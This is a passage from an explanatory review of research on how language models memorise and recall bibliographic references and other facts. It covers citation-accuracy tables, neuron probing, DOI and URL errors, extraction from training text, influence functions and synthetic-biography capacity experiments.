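| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.1 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
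| Qwen3 30B | 9.1 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, pretrained only | 10.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Moonlight 16B | 6.2 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| R1 Qwen2.5 32B | 13.3 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| R1 Qwen2.5 14B | 3.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 10.2 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |

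Authors are the weakest field for every model, at every list length. Qwen2.5 32B gave about one correct author list for every three correct titles. Author lists are hard because the topic gives little help in predicting the names, and every name has to be right. A model that gets each name right with probability 0.8 will get a list of six right only 26% of the time.

A model that gives a wrong author list may still have some information in its weights about who wrote the paper. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a model was much better at picking the right author list from several options than at writing the names out. The gap was widest for papers with a moderate number of citations, since the model did both tasks poorly for obscure papers and well for famous ones. The study concludes that many invented author lists reflect a failure to retrieve the names rather than a complete lack of knowledge.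 However, picking from options is easier, since a vague association between a name and a subject may be enough.

The two versions of Qwen3 30B have similar scores, so turning a pretrained model into a chatbot seems to have little effect on what it can recall about a reference. Further training on reasoning lowered scores more, though less consistently than Chen and colleagues suggest. They write that the R1 version of Qwen2.5 32B does worse on every field, but their table shows no drop for authors. The main drop is for DOIs, from 53.5% to 18.8%. The R1 version of the 14-billion-parameter model does worse on all five fields.

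Accuracy also depends on a reference's position in the list. The first two references were the most reliable, and the error rate rose sharply at the third, then stayed roughly level. Longer lists were therefore less accurate on average. Qwen3 30B got 55.2% of titles right in lists of five and 34.4% in lists of 15. The team attributes this to models using up their most reliable memories first. If so, a reference's position gives some indication of whether to trust it.

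The citation style named in the prompt had no statistically significant effect on error rates, which differed by less than four percentage points across the eight styles for any given field. But the models had to write every reference into the same five labelled fields whatever the style, so the test doesn't show whether a model recalls more when it writes an ordinary reference in one style rather than another.

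The DOI figures also need caution. Qwen2.5 32B got 53.5% of its DOIs right but only 40.2% of its titles, so at least 13% of its references had a "correct" DOI with a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has stored an unusual number of identifiers, but their checking method could be part of the reason. When a reference included a DOI, the program looked up the record for that DOI and compared the other fields with it. A DOI belonging to some other paper could therefore count as correct while the title and authors counted as wrong. The web check may have caught some of these cases, but the team doesn't report how many.

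### Why the two studies differ on years and authors

In Niimi's extended analysis, the year is the worst-learned field, and its accuracy is unrelated to citation count (a correlation of 0.04). In Chen's data, models get the year right about as often as the title. Both results could be true, because Niimi's is about how accuracy changes with citation count, while Chen's is an average across papers. For example, a model could get 40% of years right for both famous and obscure papers.

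Niimi's prompt probably also made the years less accurate. It asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023. In all four errors that *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* compares with the real records, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, while the papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi's explanation is that the model estimates the year from when a topic was most active. A simpler explanation would be that the model copied the template or tried to satisfy the word "recent". That would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that models keep to a requested range of years even when they have to invent the papers.

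The field-by-field analysis could also hide a real trend because Niimi left out the 15 references that were correct in every field. If GPT-4.1 recalls a famous paper's title, authors and venue, the reference stays in the analysis when the year is wrong but drops out when the year and the numbers are also right. This makes years look less accurate for famous papers than they are. In the first version of the study, which describes a few sample records, Niimi even lists the year among the fields that the model tended to reproduce exactly.

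Many computer-science papers appear online as preprints a year or so before a conference or journal publishes them, so a reference can reasonably give either year. Chen and colleagues resolved such cases with their web check, while Niimi required an exact match.

The studies' results on authors differ less than they appear to. Niimi scored the first author separately from the co-authors and accepted a shortened list if the names in it were right, while Chen and colleagues scored the author list as a single field. Niimi's co-author results are the closer comparison, and they were also poor for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. The studies also used different models. Chen's have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, sizes at which Smith's formula predicts weak recall, while Niimi used GPT-4.1, a commercial model near the top of OpenAI's range in 2025.

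### Signals inside the model for each field

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 32B. They fed the finished references back into the model with a label around each field and recorded the activity at every token. Then they trained probes to tell correct fields from wrong ones and tested the probes on topics left out of the training data.

They report the results as AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong example than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields. A probe that could detect wrong author lists was thus almost useless for detecting wrong titles.

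This is surprising, because when a model invents a whole paper, all the fields are wrong together, so one might expect a common signal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. The probes may instead have learned surface features of the text. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the network has done little processing, so it may have learned which years are often wrong. When the team repeated the test on Mistral Small 24B, probes trained on one field worked noticeably better on others, so the separation isn't a general property of language models.

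The team then searched for individual neurons, the units inside a layer, whose activity went with errors. They measured each neuron's contribution as

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the set of weights through which it affects the layer's output, and y is that output. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they selected between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) that predicted errors in repeated samples of the data. They switched these neurons off, or multiplied their activation by four, and had the model write new references. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

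| Correct entries in the targeted field | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in all five fields. The team calls this the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors, but did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and amplifying any few hundred neurons might disrupt the output. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%.

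Switching the neurons off is the more useful test. It improved titles and authors by about six percentage points, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. These results don't support the abstract's claim that switching them off improves performance across fields. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones, but mainly because the random control did so much harm.

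Each condition also covered only about 100 references, so a difference of six points is about six references. Author accuracy rose to 23.7% when the team switched off the author neurons, to 23.2% when they switched off the year neurons, and to 23.7% when they amplified the DOI neurons. These different changes had nearly the same effect, so some of it is probably chance. The experiment is a reasonable first attempt to find causes inside the model, but it doesn't yet show that particular neurons produce errors in particular fields.

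### Links and identifiers

Some web addresses follow a rule, so a model can write one correctly by generalising, without having memorised it. The address of an English Wikipedia article is a fixed beginning followed by the article's title. A model that knows this rule and can guess the title can compose the address.

In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, quiz questions and asked which Wikipedia pages would contain the answers, supplying the fixed beginning of the address. More than 68% of the addresses were valid, even when the model had to give ten per question. On one set of questions, after the model had seen a few examples, its first address led to a page containing the answer 79.7% of the time. It did many times better when the answer was among the million most common subjects on Wikipedia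 than when it was rarer.

When asked directly which sea creatures form a group called a "smack", the model answered "dolphins". When asked for pages instead, it put the article on jellyfish, the right answer, first. Nine of the ten addresses it gave existed. The tenth ended in "Smack_(group)", following Wikipedia's convention of adding a word in brackets to an ambiguous title. The model had composed valid addresses by the same rule, but this page does not exist.

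Most of the web is less regular. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on 5,000 real searches from September 2026 in which most users had wanted one particular page. The models had to list ten addresses per search from memory. GPT-6 Astra's first address was the right page 37.5% of the time and on the right site 52.4% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 36.8% and 52.7%. A site's name appears in every link to it and often matches the organisation's name, whereas the rest of an address may follow no rule that an outsider could know.

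Between 38% and 61% of the addresses, depending on the model, were in a list of 349 million pages that people had clicked on. Some of the others may be real pages that are missing from the list. The instructions also required at least ten addresses, which encourages guessing. The team did not keep the logs that would confirm that the GPT-6 models worked without search.

Xu and colleagues ran this test to compare chatbots with their own model, which they had trained on past searches to name pages. Their model can only produce identifiers of pages in its index, so it can't invent one, and it put the right page first in 59.8% of the same searches. It could still name the wrong page, because it had to learn which page matched which search. On searches it had never seen, its accuracy was 6% for pages paired with one search in training and 35% for pages paired with more than 50. Chatbots can still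 give invented links when they have access to search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the links from search-assisted systems had probably never existed.

A DOI is usually harder to infer than a web address. It begins with a number for the publisher or other registrant, which a model can learn from many examples, but the publisher decides what follows. If the rest is seven arbitrary digits, a model that knows the format but not this particular DOI has at best a one in ten chance of guessing each digit, or one in ten million for all seven. To write them reliably, it must have memorised them. DOIs for preprints on arXiv, which hosts much of computer science, are easier because they contain the year and month in which the paper appeared, so the model has to memorise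 only the remaining digits. This may be one reason Chen's models did as well as they did.

*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much worse result. When a model tried to reconstruct the records of 50 publications, it left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere, and four led to other publications. The PubMed number that Topaz and colleagues traced to an orthodontics paper was the same kind of error as those four. This error is especially likely with numbers that an index assigns in sequence, because almost any number in the range belongs to some paper. A working link therefore shows that a model has recalled an identifier only if it leads to the paper that the reference names.

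## Comparing model output with the training text

An index of published work can show that a paper exists, but not whether a model was trained on it. To find that out, researchers need the training text, which most companies keep private. They therefore mostly study open models, such as GPT-Neo and Pythia, which were trained on the Pile, and OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of its training data.

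### Continuing a passage word for word

The most direct test, called extraction, gives the model the beginning of a passage from the training text and checks whether the model continues it exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test on four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They took about 500,000 passages of up to 500 tokens from the Pile and gave the models all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each. The models wrote the most likely token at each step, and a passage counted as memorised only if all 50 tokens matched.

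Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the memorisation rate by about 19 percentage points. The rate also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the Pile. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a model can store a passage in its weights and still fail to produce it when the prompt is short.

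These percentages are far higher than for typical text because the team deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample, the largest model completed about 7% of passages, even with 950 tokens of context.

Larger models might also complete more passages because they predict all text better. To check this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so GPT-Neo must have completed most of its passages because it had seen them in training.

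When the smaller models failed, they often produced text resembling a fabricated reference. One prompt came from a list of quotations and stopped partway through a remark about how people receive new ideas. The 6-billion-parameter model finished the remark and credited it to William James, as the Pile does. The 2.7-billion-parameter model gave it a different ending and credited George Bernard Shaw, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave it yet another ending and credited Thomas Paine.

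A model can also continue with the wrong piece of training text. For passages that occurred about 100 times, 15.8% of continuations matched the passage the team had chosen, but 32.6% matched some passage in the Pile with the same beginning. GPT-5 made a similar mistake with the two Yamashita papers when it gave a real record that belonged to another paper.

How much a model memorises also depends on how its developers prepare the text. Meta trained its OPT models on a modified version of the Pile with duplicates removed. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful preparation or other differences between the two collections caused this.

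### The probability of a passage

The test above gives a yes or no for each passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how likely a model is to write the passage, by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens, as in the earlier example of the famous and obscure references. The model doesn't have to generate any text, because running it once on the whole passage gives the probability of each token. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. The paper counts a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average (strictly, a geometric mean) of about 0.87 per token.

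They applied this to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. In each book they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the other 50 as the target. They measured how much of the book fell within at least one extracted target. The table shows this coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. The Pile includes Books3, so all three models had both books in their training text.

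| Share of the book covered | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| *Harry Potter*, probability at least 50% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, probability at least 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim*, probability at least 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers 96.3% of *Harry Potter*. Given the first few words, it also wrote out nearly the whole book. But it memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. The average for a collection is therefore very weak evidence about any one work, and this is likely true of papers too.

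Models of similar size also differ in how much they memorise. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3. But Meta used it for every Llama model, and the newer ones still tend to memorise more than older ones of the same size.

Low coverage doesn't prove that a book is missing from the weights. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For some books, coverage stayed close to zero however long the prompt was.

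High coverage is much easier to interpret, because the team also tested books that the models could not have seen. *Great Big Beautiful Life* came out in 2025, after Meta had collected the text for Llama 3.1. No passage in it reached a probability of 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The team also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training text did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The team could extract only famous quotations in the book, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned these elsewhere. Extraction therefore shows that a model has seen a text, but not which copy it saw.

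This reasoning applies only partly to references. Fifty tokens of prose are practically impossible to guess, but a reference is shorter and much of it is formatting, so only the names and title words could be evidence that a model had memorised it.

### Exact matches that need no storage

When Carlini and colleagues repeated their work on Google's T5 models, the models unexpectedly reproduced passages that occurred 138 to 158 times in the training text more easily than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. The first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

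Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided exact matches into three kinds to deal with such cases. They started from a list of every passage in the Pile that a Pythia model continued exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt, and sorted the passages by simple rules:

- **Recitation:** the passage has at least six duplicates in the training text. Software licences and Bible verses are typical.
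- **Reconstruction:** the passage repeats itself or counts upwards, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned the pattern can continue such a passage without ever having seen it.
- **Recollection:** the passage is neither heavily duplicated nor one of these patterns, but the model reproduces it anyway.

Recitation accounted for most of the matches at every model size. Reconstruction hardly grew with size, so even the small models had learned to count and repeat. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of matches for the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% for the 12-billion-parameter model. This growth fits the finding that larger models cite less famous papers, since their extra capacity goes disproportionately to text they have rarely seen.

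The rules recognise only two patterns, so code that follows any other template counts as recollection even if the model worked it out. Many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts, or code close to a template, and the team suspects that the models had learned small variations on common wording. The models therefore probably stored a smaller share of truly rare text than these figures suggest. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tries further categories, including one for guesses.

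Prashanth and colleagues also found that, among rarely duplicated passages, the models were less likely to memorise those containing rare tokens. An unusual prompt made memorisation more likely, perhaps because only one continuation had ever followed it in the training text. If the same holds for references, a distinctive title should make it easier for a model to recall the authors, but an unusual surname should be harder to memorise.

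In their statistical model, further copies made little difference once a passage had six duplicates, whereas Carlini and colleagues found a steady rise up to hundreds of copies. These results may not conflict, because the statistical model also included how predictable the passage was to Pythia. Repetition can make a passage more predictable, so the effect of extra copies may have appeared as an effect of predictability.

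### Counting the documents behind an answer

Most facts can be stated in many ways, so a search for one sentence about where Dante was born would miss the others a model could have learned it from. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, therefore counted documents instead of searching for exact wording. They used a program to recognise names in five large text collections, including the Pile. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

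The count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training text had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. The number of documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence predicted accuracy less well, and didn't predict it at all for questions with fewer than five joint mentions. So for rare facts, the model needs text that links the two names, even if it has a lot of text about each one separately.

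The counts of relevant documents are too high because a page can mention both names without answering the question. The team read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using human answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Given the necessary text, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when given a paragraph containing the answer.

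The team then tested causation directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few.

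The team deleted about 30% of C4, and the second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general. They tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the drop on those questions could still come partly from the general decline. A third model trained on C4 with a random 30% missing would have shown how much of the drop came from having less text overall. The drop still makes it likely that the documents matter, because the general decline was slight.

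Document counts agreed closely across the five collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. This makes it reasonable to use an open collection to estimate what a closed model was trained on, at least for general knowledge. The estimate may be less reliable for scholarly papers, since developers vary in how many they include.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a BLOOM model would have to be to match human accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but a later section gives more than a quintillion (10¹⁸). Like Smith and colleagues' estimate for references, these figures deserve little weight because they are extrapolated far beyond the sizes of the models used to produce them.

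#### Do the model's probabilities follow the counts?

If a model recalls facts in proportion to how often it has seen them, its probabilities should follow the counts. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this mainly with Pythia models and the Pile. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the correct answers and estimated from the training text how strongly one goes with the other:

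P(answer phrase | question phrase) = times both occur in the same document ÷ times the question phrase occurs

They then ranked the pairs twice, once by this number and once by the probability the model assigned to the answer phrase. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

On TriviaQA, the correlation reached more than 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and fell as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. In their translations, larger models also produced more pairs of phrases that never occurred together in the Pile. Wang and colleagues conclude that factual questions depend more on memorisation, while translation and reasoning depend more on generalisation.

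Translation quality still improved with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the training text. Kandpal's result, that accuracy rises with document counts, therefore doesn't prove that a model is recalling particular content, because more examples can also teach a general skill. That is a less plausible explanation for a model knowing Dante's birthplace, since no general skill would tell it that he was born in Florence.

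The evidence on mathematics is weak. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so they count a low correlation as generalisation even if the model is just bad at the task. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems. The team found the same pattern in two OLMo models, but they report accuracy only for the one with 7 billion parameters, which did no better.

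In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for TriviaQA to use phrases that were either common or uncommon in the training text. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of questions correctly with the common phrasing and 29.8% with the uncommon phrasing. Pythia 12B answered 28.7% and 23.2% correctly. Familiar wording may make facts easier to recall, although the uncommon instructions may also have been less clear.

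### Tracing a response to its training text

OLMoTrace, a public tool for the OLMo models, starts with what the model has just written, whereas the methods above start with a passage or question that researchers have chosen. It searches the full training text of OLMo 2 32B (3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

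The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the training text in advance by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the response, the program looks up where the response from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries. The program repeats this for every word in the response and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

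Most matches are uninteresting because they are common phrases like "in the middle of the". The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For a typical response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

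In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training text and showed the documents containing them. This helps a reader check a claim, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the response or as evidence for it. The model might have learned the fact from hundreds of other documents with different wording. The tool matches false statements as readily as true ones, and it shows only ten documents even when thousands match.

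A match also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variable names had been changed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first much less often, because each changed name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared.

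References would cause similar trouble, because a match can't run past a full stop and the full stops in initials and abbreviations would cut many references into fragments. An invented reference could also produce plenty of matches. For the RFM paper that GPT-4.1 invented, the search would find the real journal's name and the borrowed title words in any training text that contained them, and a careless reader might take those matches as confirmation that the paper exists.

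*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the OLMoTrace method to study moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. It found little overlap with the training text in any language. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The paper presents this as a sign that the model doesn't copy its judgements. However, a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain only a small share of the matching words in any case.

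### Estimating which documents mattered

To find out whether a document caused an answer, one could train the model again without it and compare the results. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model instead. In simplified form:

influence ≈ g_answer · H⁻¹ g_document

Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on a text would change with a small change in each weight. The influence is positive if training on the document moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. The matrix H accounts for the rest of the training text, which constrains the weights more in some directions than in others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

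In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

The researchers found a document containing the answer among the 500 most influential for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so an exact search for the English wording would have missed them. For the mathematics questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

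The influential documents for mathematics questions mostly showed how to solve similar problems. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included a JavaScript function that calculates slopes and a textbook exercise with the formula. With the larger model, documents explaining the method were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and individual documents usually had more influence on them.

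This is the clearest evidence that the two kinds of answer draw on training text differently. A model can calculate the slope of a line, but it probably needs to have seen the correct surname for a reference, just as it would the year a library opened. Seeing it isn't always enough, though. The team chose 40 factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For the smaller model, 22 of the questions (55%) had a highly influential document containing the answer, so it must have got at least two of those wrong.

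The study's main weakness is that its 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, were only a sample of the training text, so the models might have learned the mathematics answers from rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained documents with worked steps for many of the arithmetic questions, and these had little influence. The researchers also ignored the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they tested only simple mathematics.

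Influence scores are estimates. The team checked them by removing the most influential documents from a smaller set used for further training, then repeating that training. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method for further training, but they couldn't repeat all of pretraining to check it there.

### Applying the tests to a reference

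*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation. The tests can still distinguish them for some references. Suppose OLMo correctly cites an obscure paper. If the reference appears in the training text and the model gives high probabilities to the surnames and page numbers, recall is by far the best explanation.

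Even if the complete reference never appears in the training text, the model may have recalled its parts from different places, such as the title from a blog post and the journal from an author's home page. Counting the documents that mention both the title and an author would help to check this. A correct author would suggest generalisation or luck only if the search found none, and even then the search could have missed a paraphrased title or a differently spelled name.

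Searching the training text can show which parts of an invented reference it contained, whereas Niimi could rely only on resemblances. Influence functions could then estimate which documents made the wrong surname more likely, if those documents were in the sample.

When a model names a real paper but invents its co-authors, longer prompts could help show whether it has stored the real names. Researchers could supply the title and first author, then add the second author, and see whether the model gets the remaining names right. If it does, the names were probably in the weights and the shorter prompt failed to elicit them, as with much of *Beloved*. If it doesn't, the model may never have stored them, although a different prompt might still work.

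## Training experiments on how facts are learned

Searching the training text shows which facts a model could have learned, but it doesn't reliably show what made the model learn them, because a common fact also tends to appear in more wordings, on more websites and beside more related material. To separate these influences, some researchers write the training text themselves. They invent people, decide how often and in what words each one appears, and train a model from scratch. If two training runs differ only in their text, any difference in recall beyond chance must come from the text.

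### Invented biographies

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. A program picked each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random. The employer determined the city of work. The program then put these facts into six template sentences. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". According to the other sentences, she spent her childhood in Princeton, earned a communications degree at MIT and worked at Meta in Menlo Park. One of the questions about these biographies is "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

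Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters on biographies of a group of people, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of them. They tested it on questions about the other half, which it could answer only from the biographies. For example, nothing about one woman's name suggests Princeton, so the model couldn't work out that answer from general knowledge.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies, but changing the text helped far more.

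| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, one sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Probes on the model's internal activity suggest why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could identify Anya's employer about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it almost always succeeded. The model had linked the employer to the details before it, such as the birth date and the university, which a question that gives only her name doesn't supply. After training on five shuffled wordings, a probe could read nearly all six details as soon as the name had appeared. The same explanation fits birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the single biographies. The model answered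 33% of questions about them correctly.

References may have the same problem. A reference list usually gives the authors before the title, so a model trained on text that mentions a paper only in reference lists might continue from the authors to the title but fail to name the authors when given the title. This could also help explain why the model in *Dreaming Up Authors* recognised author lists that it could not write out. Nobody has tested this by training a model on controlled references.

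A model can learn to answer questions about a fact without seeing paraphrases of it. When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, whom they call "celebrities", the model correctly answered more questions about everyone else. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one biography per person. Training on questions from the start seems to change how a model stores facts.

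### Bits per parameter

The same kind of text makes it possible to measure how much a model can store. A choice among 300 equally likely universities carries log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. If a model gives the right university a probability of p, it has learned

bits learned = log₂ 300 + log₂ p

which is 8.2 bits when p is 1, 7.2 when p is ½, and zero when p is 1/300, a blind guess. All of one person's details, leaving aside the name, come to 47.6 bits.

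Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, added up these bits for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held about 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they held about 1 bit per parameter at their best. The models' depth and width made little difference. Storing each trained weight in 8 bits instead of 16 also made little difference, but storing it in 4 bits more than halved the capacity.

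They also tested a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Their version used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model of the same total size had only 1.3 times its capacity. So the total size of such a model matters more for factual recall than the size of the part in use at any moment.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random strings instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. A model can predict such strings better than chance only by memorising them, so the team's formula for memorised bits reduces to:

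memorised bits = 704 + log₂ p(string)

In models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total memorised rose as the team added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. If it trained on a million strings, it could hold an average of only 25 of the 704 bits in each.

Morris and colleagues trained models on short extracts from web pages. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting unseen text, but it improved once the text exceeded its capacity. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store every extract has to store the patterns the extracts share. With enough training text, the models completed extracts they had trained on no more often than extracts they had never seen, so even their exact completions came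 from generalisation.

A model trained on trillions of tokens may still have memorised some of its training text. The team had removed duplicates, so no passage was more common than another, whereas the passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted had been repeated many times.

#### Why the two figures differ

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first and combines them into a range of 2 to 4. Allen-Zhu and Li, who arrived at 2 bits, counted only facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. They also checked that the models could give most of these facts in answer to new questions. Morris and colleagues, who arrived at 3.6, counted every bit of an exact sequence, which a model only had to predict in its original order. The 2-bit figure is more relevant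 to answering questions about papers, and the 3.6-bit figure to reciting text.

#### How many references could a model hold?

Suppose a reference takes 200 bits, as it would if 20 of its tokens were each as hard to guess as one choice among about 1,000. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters that stored nothing else could hold

8,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 200 = 80,000,000 references

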